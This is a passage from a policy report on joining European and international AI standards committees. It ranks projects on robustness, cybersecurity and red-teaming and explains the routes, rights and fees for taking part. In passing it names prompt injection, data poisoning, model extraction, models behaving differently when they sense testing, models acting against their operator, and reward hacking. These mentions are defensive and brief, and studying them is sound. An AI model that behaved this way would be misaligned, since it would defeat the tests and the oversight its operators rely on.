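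This criticism gives a safety-focused participant a good argument, because the Commission's request requires standards to include at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. For systems built on language models, these could include tests with reworded instructions, very long conversations, or tasks in which the model takes many steps without supervision. Another test could check whether a system behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. That test would be harder to defend as generally accepted practice, but the others are ordinary engineering.

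### Cybersecurity: prEN 18282 and ETSI EN 304 223

WG 5 is drafting the cybersecurity standard, which supports Article 15(5). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), applies to high-risk systems but, according to its introduction, can also apply to other systems. A frontier-model developer could therefore use it voluntarily, but would gain no presumption of conformity under Chapter V.

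The draft covers several kinds of attack that matter for frontier models, such as poisoning the training data, hiding instructions in a document that the model will read, and copying a model by questioning it repeatedly. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the main kinds of attack.

However, its separate clause on generative models takes up only about a page, while the measures for other threats take up around eleven. The clause on red-team testing takes up less than a page. A participant could propose more detail in both clauses, for example on how much time and expertise the testers should have.

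Two limits on the draft's scope are harder to change. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from a badly protected server would mostly fall outside it. The draft also focuses on attacks by unauthorised third parties. A model that acts against its operator's wishes without any attacker would be a matter for the standards on risk management, robustness or human oversight.

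The enquiry in Germany ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). As with risk management, a newcomer will therefore probably have more influence on the next version than on this one.

ETSI has already published a standard on a similar subject, EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as 13 principles and requirements covering five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life. It applies to models as well as systems and explicitly includes generative AI, so it fits frontier models better than prEN 18282 does. ETSI's Technical Committee for Securing Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Scott Cadzow, is responsible for it.

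The ETSI standard gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC. But under that request, the two must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, especially on cybersecurity. Requirements for protecting model weights could therefore start in ETSI and later be adopted in a standard with legal effect. Because the ETSI standard is finished, a participant would have to propose them for a revision or a supporting document. This is a reasonable project for someone whose employer already belongs to ETSI, but few others would have reason to start there.

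### International work on testing and language models

The international AI subcommittee, SC 42, is working on several texts about generative AI. The most practical for frontier safety is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming. It belongs to a series on testing AI that Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing and can later turn into a full standard.

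Red-teaming results are hard to compare without agreed rules for reporting them. If testers fail to make a model produce dangerous instructions, the model may be safe, or the testers may have tried for only an afternoon. A participant could propose that reports state how long the testers worked, what expertise and access they had, and whether they tested the model without its safeguards. Such rules would be useful well beyond Europe, and European standards could refer to them for testing methods.

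ISO/IEC NP 26200 is a broader project on large language models ("NP" marks a new project proposal). ETUC reported its approval in February 2026. The planned standard is meant to define testing methods, performance criteria, risk management protocols and practices for responsible deployment. It would also include measures against bias and guidance for particular industries. The listed areas of use include healthcare, finance, education and public services.

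This is a lot for one document, so severe risks could easily get only a paragraph. A participant who joins now, before the structure is settled, could ask for a separate part on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. But if the other experts want a guide for companies that deploy chatbots, the time would probably be better spent on TS 42119-8.

Portail Qualité lists two other relevant projects in SC 42. ISO/IEC TS 25568 will give guidance on risks in generative AI systems. ISO/IEC 25870 covers the data organisations should include in AI incident reports, which could help developers with the reports that Article 55 requires.

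### A US project on frontier risks

INCITS 594202x is the only project considered here that is specifically about frontier AI. INCITS is a US standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the project as a framework for managing the distinctive risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management process.

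In June 2026, ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. Rohit Israni chairs the responsible INCITS committee. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, supports the work. Its members know more than most about testing frontier models, but they would have to meet any demanding requirement. Participants from outside these companies could therefore make a big difference, particularly on when a developer should delay a release and who should check its safety claims.

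A US standard has no legal effect in the EU and would have to pass through several stages to gain it. The United States could first propose the text to SC 42 as a new international project, or submit a finished standard for a faster vote. The countries in SC 42 would then decide whether to take it up, and their experts could change it. ANSI's announcement does not mention an international version.

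An international text can then become a European standard in two main ways. SC 42 and JTC 21 can develop it in parallel, with one of them in the lead, or CEN and CENELEC can adopt it after publication. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO makes this possible. The logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was developed in parallel, with SC 42 in the lead. For ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, JTC 21 chose direct adoption and held an enquiry that ended in February 2026.

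When CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard, it becomes a European standard but does not gain legal effect under the Act. The European Commission accepts an international text as the basis for a harmonised standard only if its definitions, objectives and requirements are consistent with the Act. ETUC points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to become a harmonised standard, even if it is adopted. ISO/IEC 24970 may support part of Article 12, on record-keeping, if the Commission assesses it positively. JTC 21 has been cautious too, and ETUC reported in 2024 that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

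An American text on frontier risks would face another obstacle, because the Commission has not requested standards on general-purpose models. At present the text could at most become a European standard that carries no presumption of conformity. If the Commission makes a request around 2027 or 2028, JTC 21 would need a starting point. A finished framework from SC 42 would then have an advantage over starting from scratch, because European committees prefer to use international texts where they can.

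The text would also have to fit the law. ANSI's description concentrates on public safety and security, but systemic risk under the AI Act also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A participant could compare the US draft with the Act and the Code's safety and security chapter, and propose compatible definitions early. Otherwise, the text could face the same objection as ISO/IEC 42001.

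### Choosing a project

For most newcomers, robustness looks like the best choice. It is less directly about frontier models than the US project, but drafting has only recently restarted, and the result could gain legal effect before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses apply in December 2027. INCITS is the better first choice for someone who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse or works in the United States. Risk management ranks third because it is legally important, even though participants can now mostly influence only the next edition.

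The ranking below reflects these judgements. An expert in protecting model weights would be more useful in a cybersecurity group than in a higher-ranked project. The choice of project may also depend on access to a national committee. "Once cited" assumes that the Commission finds the standard fit for citation.

| Rank | Project | Relevance to frontier models | Openness in December 2026 | Legal effect under the AI Act |
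|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prEN 18229-5, robustness | Medium: behaviour of models inside high-risk systems | High: new project since August 2026 | Presumption for Article 15(4) once cited |
| 2 | INCITS 594202x, frontier AI risks | High: the only project specifically on frontier risks | High: call for participants in June 2026 | None; would need international and European adoption, a Commission request and citation |
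| 3 | prEN 18228, risk management | Medium: misuse, testing and hazards | Low for this edition, higher for the next | Presumption for Article 9 once cited |
| 4 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, benchmarking and red-teaming | High for testing methods | Medium: in development | None; European standards could refer to it |
| 5 | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Medium: attacks on models, but little on conventional theft | Low for this edition, higher for the next | Presumption for Article 15(5) once cited |
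| 6 | ISO/IEC NP 26200, language models | Medium: broad scope, with severe risks only a possible part | High: approved as a new project by February 2026 | None |
| 7 | prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Low: how well a system performs its task | High: new project since August 2026 | Presumption for Article 15(3) once cited |
| 8 | ETSI EN 304 223, cybersecurity | Medium: covers models as well as systems | Low: already published | None directly; CEN and CENELEC must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate |

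## Why few participants work on frontier-model safety

Anyone who joins one of these projects to work on frontier models will find few others with the same aim. In public sources, only two organisations in JTC 21 say they work on the risks of such models: the French non-profit SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab, which turns safety research into text for standards.

### The known participants

| Participant | Committee | Role | Latest evidence |
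|---|---|---|---|
| James Gealy, SaferAI | JTC 21 | Co-leads and co-edits the risk management standard, prEN 18228 | May 2026 |
| James Gealy, SaferAI | SC 42 | Edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming; leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications | May 2026 |
| Unnamed SaferAI representatives | JTC 21 | Attended the Copenhagen plenary in national delegations | November 2025 |
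| Koen Holtman, AI Standards Lab | JTC 21 | Dutch expert; wrote a style guide for contributions to a planned risk catalogue | May 2024 |
| Nobody identified | ETSI | Unknown | None |

Z/Yen's podcast page *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes Gealy as co-editor of the European standard, while AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* calls him co-project leader. He spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft. His preliminary work item seems to be the closest SC 42 has to a project on frontier safety. But committees use such items to explore a topic before deciding whether to start a formal project, so it may never become a standard.

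Holtman started the AI Standards Lab in March 2023 as a pilot within AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In a recruitment post for early 2024, the Lab said its contributions to JTC 21 would focus on frontier systems. It wanted two or three analysts to turn safety research into checklists of risk sources, harms and countermeasures, and was still looking for funding. The Lab later published a long catalogue of this kind, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which avoids text under third-party copyright, presumably so that committees can reuse it.

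WG 2 had meanwhile set aside the contributions to its own risk catalogue, probably including the Lab's texts, to finish the risk management standard sooner. ETUC reported in December 2025 that WG 2 would return to the catalogue in 2026. The checklist that Portail Qualité lists as a planned technical report is presumably the same project.

The list is incomplete because the committee's membership is not public. An engineer at a frontier developer or an official in a ministry may care about severe risks without saying so in a public profile. Others may work only in a national mirror committee. The empty row for ETSI means the number is unknown, not zero.

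Even so, the true number is probably small. Gealy and Holtman make up about 1% of the more than 200 experts registered with JTC 21. If ten times as many experts worked on frontier-model safety, they would still be only about 10% of the committee. But the pair's posts give them more influence than their share of the committee would, because Gealy helps lead work on the requested standard most important to frontier-model safety and edits the main international text on red-teaming.

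### Which explanations have evidence

No one seems to have published a survey of AI safety researchers on why they stay out of standards committees. The best evidence comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative interviewed 50 experts on AI standards.

They deliberately chose interviewees with different perspectives, including people who write standards, work for competing bodies such as business consortia, or use standards in companies and governments. The semi-structured interviews covered the current standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and which institutions should fill the gaps.

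The study has some limits for this purpose. Its case study is fairness in large language models, not catastrophic risk, and the study states that this case is not meant to represent all areas. It rarely reports how many interviewees held a given view. ISO funded the research, although the conclusion that ISO should stay away from the frontier is unflattering to the sponsor.

The most directly supported explanation is that developers prefer other forums. Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, such as OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. These companies have no tradition of taking part and little reason to start, because chatbots work without a standard on risk, whereas internet products needed common protocols to work at all.

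Developers can also turn to the Frontier Model Forum or to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi found that such bodies work faster than ISO and publish documents that often serve as standards. Safety researchers have also published guidance without going through a committee. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts existing risk management guidance for developers of these models.

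This preference has exceptions. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have people on standards committees, and Anthropic has been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The Frontier Model Forum also supports the American project on frontier risks, which suggests that developers will join formal standards work if the subject is close enough to their own work.

The best-documented reason is that the Commission has requested no standard for frontier models, so someone with five hours a week for standards work has reason to spend them elsewhere. This cannot be the whole explanation, because few safety-focused participants are visible in SC 42 either, and it takes up topics that its members propose and approve, without needing a request from the Commission. If the lack of a request does keep people away, participation in JTC 21 should rise after any future request for standards on general-purpose models.

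There is also good evidence of a general shortage of experts. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reports that its expert interviewees agreed on this and also found the process hard to understand. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in it. Nobody has counted the people who understand both frontier models and standards, but a safety researcher would need a long time to become one of them. Gealy, by contrast, had a career in safety-critical engineering before he turned to AI.

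A lack of funding probably makes this shortage worse. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) found through interviews with JTC 21 experts that large companies tend to send teams, while academics and civil-society experts struggle to find time and funding. ANEC, a consumer group, reports in *Ongoing and past projects* that a grant from the European AI & Society Fund paid for its task force of nine experts, who also received training. Safety-focused groups might be able to recruit experts in the same way.

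The remaining explanations are more speculative:

- **Slow timetables.** According to Roberts and Ziosi, an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. A researcher who expects severe risks within two years might reasonably prefer to test models or advise a government. The timetables are a fact, but there is no evidence of how many people they put off.
- **Roots in product safety.** Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confuses technical specialists. This does not show that the same background puts off people who work on frontier safety. They also analyse hazards and test for failures, so product safety could just as well attract them.
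- **Little academic credit.** Roberts and Ziosi suggest crediting contributions to standards in a similar way to citations, but they present no evidence that the lack of credit keeps researchers away. Academics also outnumbered civil society in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and those in Gornet's study complained about time and money.

The product-safety approach may matter more for what participants can propose. Standards normally rely on tests that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that this is difficult for AI because the same model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. In slides for the Copenhagen plenary, Hallensleben (2025) also listed standardising "at the frontier of research"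 as a challenge. A researcher whose best method works only in their own laboratory therefore has little to offer a committee yet.

### Whether to standardise the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should not try to "standardise the frontier". They distinguish standards, which provide rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. Under their proposal, a standard could require a developer to evaluate its model, and a faster organisation such as MLCommons could supply the benchmark. Standards bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and partner with the organisations working on "leading-edge" ones.

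They considered two alternatives. The first was for new organisations to replace the traditional bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But internet companies had a commercial reason to agree with each other, whereas safety standards mainly protect other people. Companies therefore need outside pressure, which the traditional bodies can provide through their existing links to governments and certification schemes. The second was for ISO to make more use of its fast-track procedures. They thought this could weaken scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the process, and that it would still be slower than a consortium.

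Getting involved early matters because committees reuse old text. SC 42 defined risk as risk to the organisation, and no one challenged that definition until JTC 21 needed a different one. SC 42 is now updating ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terminology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) expects the revision to define AI agents, which have no internationally agreed definition. If the definition covered only agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps, any standard that used it could exclude more capable agents. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner.

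Singapore's officials also want standards earlier. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026), a report from SC 42's April 2026 plenary, says they warned that standards must keep pace with technological change. Singapore proposed TS 42119-8, which *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (Enterprise Singapore, 2026) calls the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI.

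Bisconti and Galisai show how a committee could write useful requirements before the science is settled. A standard could require laboratories to repeat a test under small, controlled changes and report how much the results vary. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, it could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. It could also require test scenarios based on known kinds of failure, including reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

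Holtman argues that disagreement among experts need not stop a safety standard. If they cannot agree on any way to verify that a system is safe enough, he says, the standard offers no way for that system to comply. He acknowledges that the AI Act gives providers other options. In practice, the effect could be much weaker than he suggests, because a working group can also leave out a controversial subject, as Pouget and colleagues point out in the guide that Holtman later helped to update.

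Both sides lack some evidence. Those who want to wait would need to show that lessons from fairness apply to frontier safety. Fairness is contentious partly because countries define it differently. One interviewee said a standard using an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in the UK. Governments disagree much less about whether a chatbot should help someone make a nerve agent, so they should find it easier to agree on the aim of a safety standard, even if they find it no easier to agree on how to measure the danger.

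They would also need to show that other organisations will write the missing specifications, and that waiting won't turn the leading developers' current habits into settled practice. The consortia MLCommons and the Partnership on AI already have formal links with SC 42. MLCommons is also contributing to TS 42119-8, where it wants to define what makes a benchmark useful. This is promising, but it covers only part of the work.

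Supporters of early involvement would need to show that early text stays useful as models change. Roberts and Ziosi provide some evidence that it may not, since many existing fairness standards assume a system that does one task, such as sorting applications into categories, and may not suit a language model. TS 42119-8 could age in the same way. ISO says it covers text-to-text systems that respond to prompts, so it may not suit an agent that operates a computer. Tracing clauses from older AI standards into current ones would show how many survived and whether they helped, but nobody seems to have done this.

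For a participant, the disagreement is small in practice. Even on Roberts and Ziosi's view, definitions, rules for reporting tests and a duty to evaluate a model before release are general enough for a standards body, and later standards are most likely to reuse them. Particular benchmarks and numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities will probably be outdated before the committee has finished, so they belong in documents that can be updated within weeks.

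### Bringing in the AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies with technical staff who study advanced models, could supply some of the missing expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three ways for them to contribute. The ratings are the authors' own judgements:

| Model | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
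|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (understanding how a model works internally) |

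Working through SC 42 would be the easiest to arrange because the committee already exists. Each country has only one member body, so an institute could not join directly and would have to advise that body or persuade it to nominate one of the institute's experts. The paper argues that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical knowledge of AI, which leaves them open to industry capture, and that advice from the institutes could help prevent this.

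The Seoul model would be faster, and its members could later submit their standards to SC 42. But most institutes would first need a wider mandate and more staff. The American-Chinese model would need strong political support from two governments that distrust each other's role in standard-setting.

When the paper appeared, the institutes had done little standards work, and Roberts and Ziosi later found that their links with standards bodies still appeared weak. The paper treats the EU's AI Office as comparable to a safety institute, but the office is part of the Commission, which assesses JTC 21's standards, so it could hardly draft them too. National institutes are freer to take part. The UK's institute, for example, could seek a nomination through BSI, which is still a member of CEN and CENELEC.

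The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a separate benchmarking institute for questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. This would fit Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, except that the institute would write the detailed requirements instead of a consortium whose members may have to meet them.

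## Joining: routes, rights and costs

A government safety institute, a freelance researcher and an engineer at an AI company would all normally join JTC 21 through the national standards body of the country where they live or work. An organisation active in several countries can also apply to JTC 21 directly as a liaison, and the four Annex III organisations can send their own experts. ETSI has a separate membership. Non-members can still comment on a draft during its public enquiry.

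Only national standards bodies vote in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026), a training course for committee officers, lists everyone else, including the Annex III organisations and the Commission, as observers without a vote. Lacking a vote matters less in the working groups, which draft the standards, because all experts there can speak and propose text, however they joined.

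| Route | Who is eligible | Documents | Speaking and drafting | Vote | Likely time to first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | People and organisations that the national body accepts | JTC 21 drafts | In national meetings | On the country's position | 1 to 3 months |
| Working group, through a national body | Experts whom the national body appoints | Working drafts | Yes | No | 2 to 6 months |
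| Annex III organisation | Experts whom ANEC, ECOS, ETUC or SBS appoints | Working drafts and the standards they refer to | Yes | No, but the organisation can file an opinion | Depends on whether it needs an expert |
| Liaison | European organisations with members from at least four countries | Working drafts of the committee that accepts them | Yes | No | 2 to 4 months |
| ETSI | Organisations | ETSI drafts | In ETSI committees only | In ETSI only | A few weeks if the employer is already a member |
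| Public enquiry | Anyone | The enquiry draft | Written comments | No | Possibly none |

The times are estimates. Only the liaison procedure has published deadlines, and they cover only part of it.

### Through a national standards body

Danish Standards says the simplest and quickest way for people to start working on ISO standards is to contact the standards body in the country where they live. The route into JTC 21 is the same, and a single registration may cover both ISO and JTC 21 work. For example, Luxembourg's national AI committee gives its 28 delegates access to JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, according to Portail Qualité. Such joint access would suit someone who wants to work on both the European robustness standard and the international text on red-teaming.

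The steps are roughly the same everywhere:

1. Ask the national body for a place on its AI mirror committee. It helps to name a project and explain what you could contribute to it.
2. Complete the paperwork. In Germany this includes a form in which the organisation sending the expert authorises them to make decisions on its behalf. DIN's *1 … 2 … 3 … dabei!*, a guide for new experts, explains that decisions about standards often have large economic consequences, so a member who had to check every point with an employer would hold up the work.
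3. Attend the national committee, read the drafts and help to write the country's comments.
4. Ask the committee to nominate you to a JTC 21 working group. Once the national body has registered you, the working group's convenor can send you documents and invitations.

Some committees may nominate a newcomer immediately, especially for a project that is short of experts. Others will want to see useful comments first.

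Working group experts have more freedom than national delegates. Under CEN and CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), experts serve in a personal capacity, whereas delegates to the full committee must present a national point of view. Experts should still know their country's position, because a draft written without regard to national positions may fail when the countries vote on it.

A country should send no more than three delegates to a committee meeting at once. JTC 21 seems to apply this limit loosely, judging by the registrations for its Copenhagen plenary, although some of those registered will have been observers or working group officers. Even so, a newcomer has little reason to try to join the delegation, because the working group has usually settled the wording of a text before it reaches the plenary.

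Most of a national member's influence comes from helping to decide the country's vote. In many national bodies each participant has one vote, according to SBS's *Proposal of the Annex III*, which asks CEN and CENELEC to assess whether participation in mirror committees is balanced. One vote per person favours organisations that can send several people, but it also gives an individual researcher the same vote as any one employee of a large company, which no other route offers.

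Language can be an obstacle. CEN and CENELEC work in English, French and German, and ask people who comment in French or German to supply an English translation. JTC 21's drafts and newsletters are in English, but a national committee may well hold its discussions in the local language. A researcher who has just moved to Germany could therefore follow the European working group easily but struggle in the national committee that nominated them.

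### Through an Annex III organisation

The Annex III organisations can join any technical committee or working group without the committee's permission. They are observers in the committees, but in the working groups their experts have the same rights as all the others. They also get free access to normative references, the other standards needed to apply a draft. SBS says that lacking this access repeatedly made it harder for their experts to take part, until CEN and CENELEC changed their policy in January 2022. SBS wants national bodies to give the same access to consumer groups and trade unions in their own countries.

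An individual can use this route only if one of the four organisations appoints them. None of the four represents AI safety as such, so the person would speak for consumers, workers, small firms or the environment. This role suits some frontier topics. ANEC, for instance, could reasonably argue that a consumer product built on a large model needs new tests after each model update. It would be harder to present biological weapons as an issue for consumers or workers.

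ANEC has invited other civil-society organisations to join it in AI standardisation and offers to answer their questions. Its work with BEUC on AI standards received funding from the Mercator Foundation. Someone with a relevant background could ask ANEC about becoming one of its experts, but ANEC must be willing to defend whatever they propose.

Only the four organisations can file an opinion, marked favourable or not favourable, when a draft goes to public enquiry or formal vote. CEN and CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* describes how this works. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC gained the right in January 2017 and SBS in September 2024. The organisation fills in a template, explains how it took part in the work, and uploads its opinion to the voting platform. All voters can see the opinion while the ballot is open, and it appears again with the results.

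The committee must then decide how to respond to the opinion, and it can choose to do nothing. After a formal vote, it must consider an unfavourable opinion at the first opportunity, usually its next meeting. The opinion does not count in the ballot, and an organisation that wants different wording has to submit an ordinary comment.

For this reason ETUC told committee officers in January 2026 that the right of opinion was "nice to have" but had "limited teeth". It does little more than highlight a position, according to ETUC's slides in the CEN-CENELEC deck, and ETUC rarely uses it. This seems a fair description of the formal effect, but an opinion might still matter in a close vote, because national bodies read it before they decide, and a head of delegation who already has doubts could quote it at home. There is no public evidence of how often this happens. CEN and CENELEC keep a register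 of opinions, which the Technical Board receives every year, so someone with access could check whether unfavourable opinions tend to precede failed votes.

The organisations can comment during the formal vote, when the public no longer can. If a committee cannot reach consensus and decides by majority, it must record any sustained opposition from them. They can also appeal against decisions on work they have contributed to.

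The Annex III organisations have limited access to the Technical Board, the body that told JTC 21 in October 2025 to finish six drafts in small groups. In a statement published by ETUC (2024), they objected to a plan to write members-only sessions of the Technical Boards into the rules and let these sessions take decisions, though they did not object to members meeting informally. The January 2026 rules provide for members-only sessions, so the organisations lost at least that part of the argument. CEN and CENELEC have promised to reinforce the four organisations' roles and rights, appoint their experts on time, and work with them on training.

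### As a liaison organisation

A liaison is an outside organisation that a committee accepts as an observer because it has useful expertise. CEN and CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021) opens this status to European associations, industry consortia and the partners in a funded European research project. The applicant must meet several conditions:

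- It has members from at least four countries whose standards bodies belong to CEN or CENELEC, and is open to members from all the others.
- It represents a significant part of the European interest in its field.
- It can show how it would help with the committee's technical work.
- The national standards bodies actively want its help.

A single national non-profit would fail the first condition, and so would most AI safety groups. A federation of such groups might pass, as might a university consortium with EU money for research on testing advanced models. The consortium could hold the status for as long as the project lasts, and its budget could include the cost of taking part.

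An organisation first sends an enquiry to the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre in Brussels, which replies with an application form. The centre aims to assess the completed form within a week. If its assessment is positive, the members of JTC 21 vote by correspondence for four weeks. The organisation must then sign an agreement before it can appoint representatives. The process therefore takes at least about five weeks, plus time for paperwork and signatures. The centre can also consult the Technical Boards, which normally take four weeks to decide, or six in holiday periods.

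Because the last condition depends on the national bodies, an applicant should talk to several of them before applying. The convenor of the relevant working group is also worth contacting, since a convenor who needs experts can explain to the members why the application deserves support.

A liaison organisation receives the committee's working documents, can submit technical contributions and can propose its own document as the basis for a standard. Its experts sit in the working groups alongside those from national bodies, but they must present the consensus view of the organisation's members. A federation could take weeks to reach that consensus on a single clause. The Technical Board can also remove a liaison that is clearly not contributing.

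The fee in 2022 was €570 a year for each committee, including its working groups. CEN and CENELEC set their fees annually, so applicants should ask for the current figure and check whether a joint committee such as JTC 21 requires one fee or two.

Partner organisation is a higher status that includes access to the Technical Boards and general assemblies. In 2022 it cost €5,700 a year for CEN and €3,420 for CENELEC, plus committee fees. It is meant for bodies that represent a large part of a European sector or interest group, so no AI safety organisation is likely to qualify soon.

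### Through ETSI

ETSI admits organisations directly, without a national nomination, and their employees can join its technical committees, including the one on securing AI. Individuals must take part through an employer or another member organisation. The annual fee depends on the member's type and size, so a small organisation should get a quote before choosing this route.

Membership gives access to ETSI's drafts and a say in its decisions, but no seat in JTC 21 and no vote on its standards.

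### Commenting without membership

Anyone can comment on a draft European standard during its public enquiry. The national standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments and send the national comments to the European committee. A commenter therefore has to convince the national mirror committee first, and it will probably drop or rewrite some proposals.

The enquiry lasts 12 weeks at European level, and CEN and CENELEC can extend it by four weeks if a member asks before it starts. The public may have less time. For the risk management draft, people had about 60 days in both the Finnish and German enquiries, presumably because the national committees then had to agree on a position.

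A commenter cannot see earlier working drafts and has no seat in the working group. But if the committee holds a meeting to resolve the comments, CEN and CENELEC require the committee to make it as easy as possible for commenters to take part, for example online. An outsider with a good technical comment should ask the national body whether a meeting is planned, because it may be the only chance to explain the proposal to the committee directly.

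This route costs almost nothing and is a sensible trial for anyone unsure about joining. Its main weakness is timing. By the time of the enquiry, the working group has usually spent a year or more on the structure, so an outsider can change a requirement much more easily than add a new subject. The enquiries on accuracy and robustness have not started yet.

People can also help without going through a standards body. MLCommons lets people join its working group on AI risk and reliability, and feeds the group's results into the ISO work on benchmarking and red-teaming. Newcomers can follow what JTC 21 is doing through a newsletter and a LinkedIn group, both listed on the CEN-CENELEC page on AI.

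### What national bodies charge

There is no common European fee for joining a mirror committee. Germany, Denmark, Luxembourg and Belgium show how much the conditions differ, and how much of this an applicant has to find out by asking:

| National body | Fee | Reductions | Individuals and foreign applicants | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN, Germany | From €309 a year for a sole trader (2025) | No contribution for staff of public bodies, universities and public research institutes, or for private consumers | Has a rate for sole traders; consumers can also apply to its Consumer Council | Guidance for new experts in German |
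| Danish Standards | Not stated | Not stated | Says everyone can join its AI committee; directs ISO experts to the body where they live | Guidance for ISO experts in English |
| ILNAS, Luxembourg | Not stated | Not stated | Addresses its AI committee to "Luxembourgish market players" | AI data sheet in English |
| NBN, Belgium | Annual membership fee | Civil-society groups asked for the fee to be lifted in 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |

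Where the cost is "not stated", there may still be a fee. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) describes the Danish offer. It is a presentation by two consultants at Danish Standards, one of whom is also the secretary of JTC 21. Denmark is a good place for residents to join, because the same office runs the national committee and the European secretariat.

Germany publishes the most detail. DIN's *FINA25* (2024) introduces the two-part system that has financed DIN's work since 2025. A contribution for each seat pays for national work, including the mirror committees, while contracts and grants pay for particular projects. The basic contribution for a seat was €1,320 in 2025. For organisations with up to 2,000 staff, the membership fee includes this contribution for one expert in two committees.

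It is therefore much cheaper for a sole trader to join DIN for €309 than to pay €1,320 for the seat alone. An organisation with two to ten staff pays €400. For larger organisations, the fee depends on the number of employees and is about €546 for 30 people. A company with 3,000 employees would pay about €6,500, and its membership doesn't include a seat. If it only wants one expert on the AI committee, it would presumably do better to pay the basic contribution and skip the membership.

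The exemptions in the table come from DIN. University researchers pay nothing, but DIN lists no specific exemption for non-profits. A German AI safety charity with six employees should therefore expect to pay €400 unless DIN agrees to treat it differently.

Private individuals in Germany can also work through DIN's Consumer Council, the DIN-Verbraucherrat, which has recruited people for a circle of AI experts and takes part in the national AI committee. A member of the circle could raise a problem there, and the council could then put it to the committee. Civic Coding (2024), a German network for AI in the public interest, includes the circle in its guide to quick and easy ways into standard-setting.

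In Belgium, the fee has become a political dispute. ETUC (2024) reported in April that the leaders of several environmental, social and consumer organisations had written to the economy minister asking for NBN to remove it. They argued that a system open only to those who pay is not inclusive. The standards bodies can reasonably reply that someone has to pay for secretaries, platforms and meetings. But a flat fee is a poor way to share that cost between a multinational and a tenants' association, and DIN's rates show that a national body can charge by size.

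### Who pays for participation

ETUC describes the business model of standard-setting as "pay to play". A company has to comply with the standards, so sending an engineer can pay for itself through lower compliance costs or better market access. A trade union or safety non-profit gets no such financial return, so it has to fund its participation from other sources.

Civic Coding (2024) similarly concluded that limited resources, missing expertise and low awareness make participation look ineffective to civil society groups in Germany. That perception may be the hardest problem to fix, because even with a grant to pay for an expert's time, a board has no assurance that three years of meetings will change a clause.

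The EU pays for part of the civil-society work. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants to the Annex III organisations are:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

This totals about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission says the funding covers most of the organisations' costs of taking part, and that it grew between 2015 and 2023 as new laws came to rely on standards.

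Funding differences help to explain who does what in JTC 21. ANEC receives almost four times as much as ETUC and has experts in all five working groups. If ETUC spent its whole grant on its 3.6 full-time standardisation posts, it would have about €100,000 for each, including overheads, and nothing left for its 14 to 17 experts' travel.

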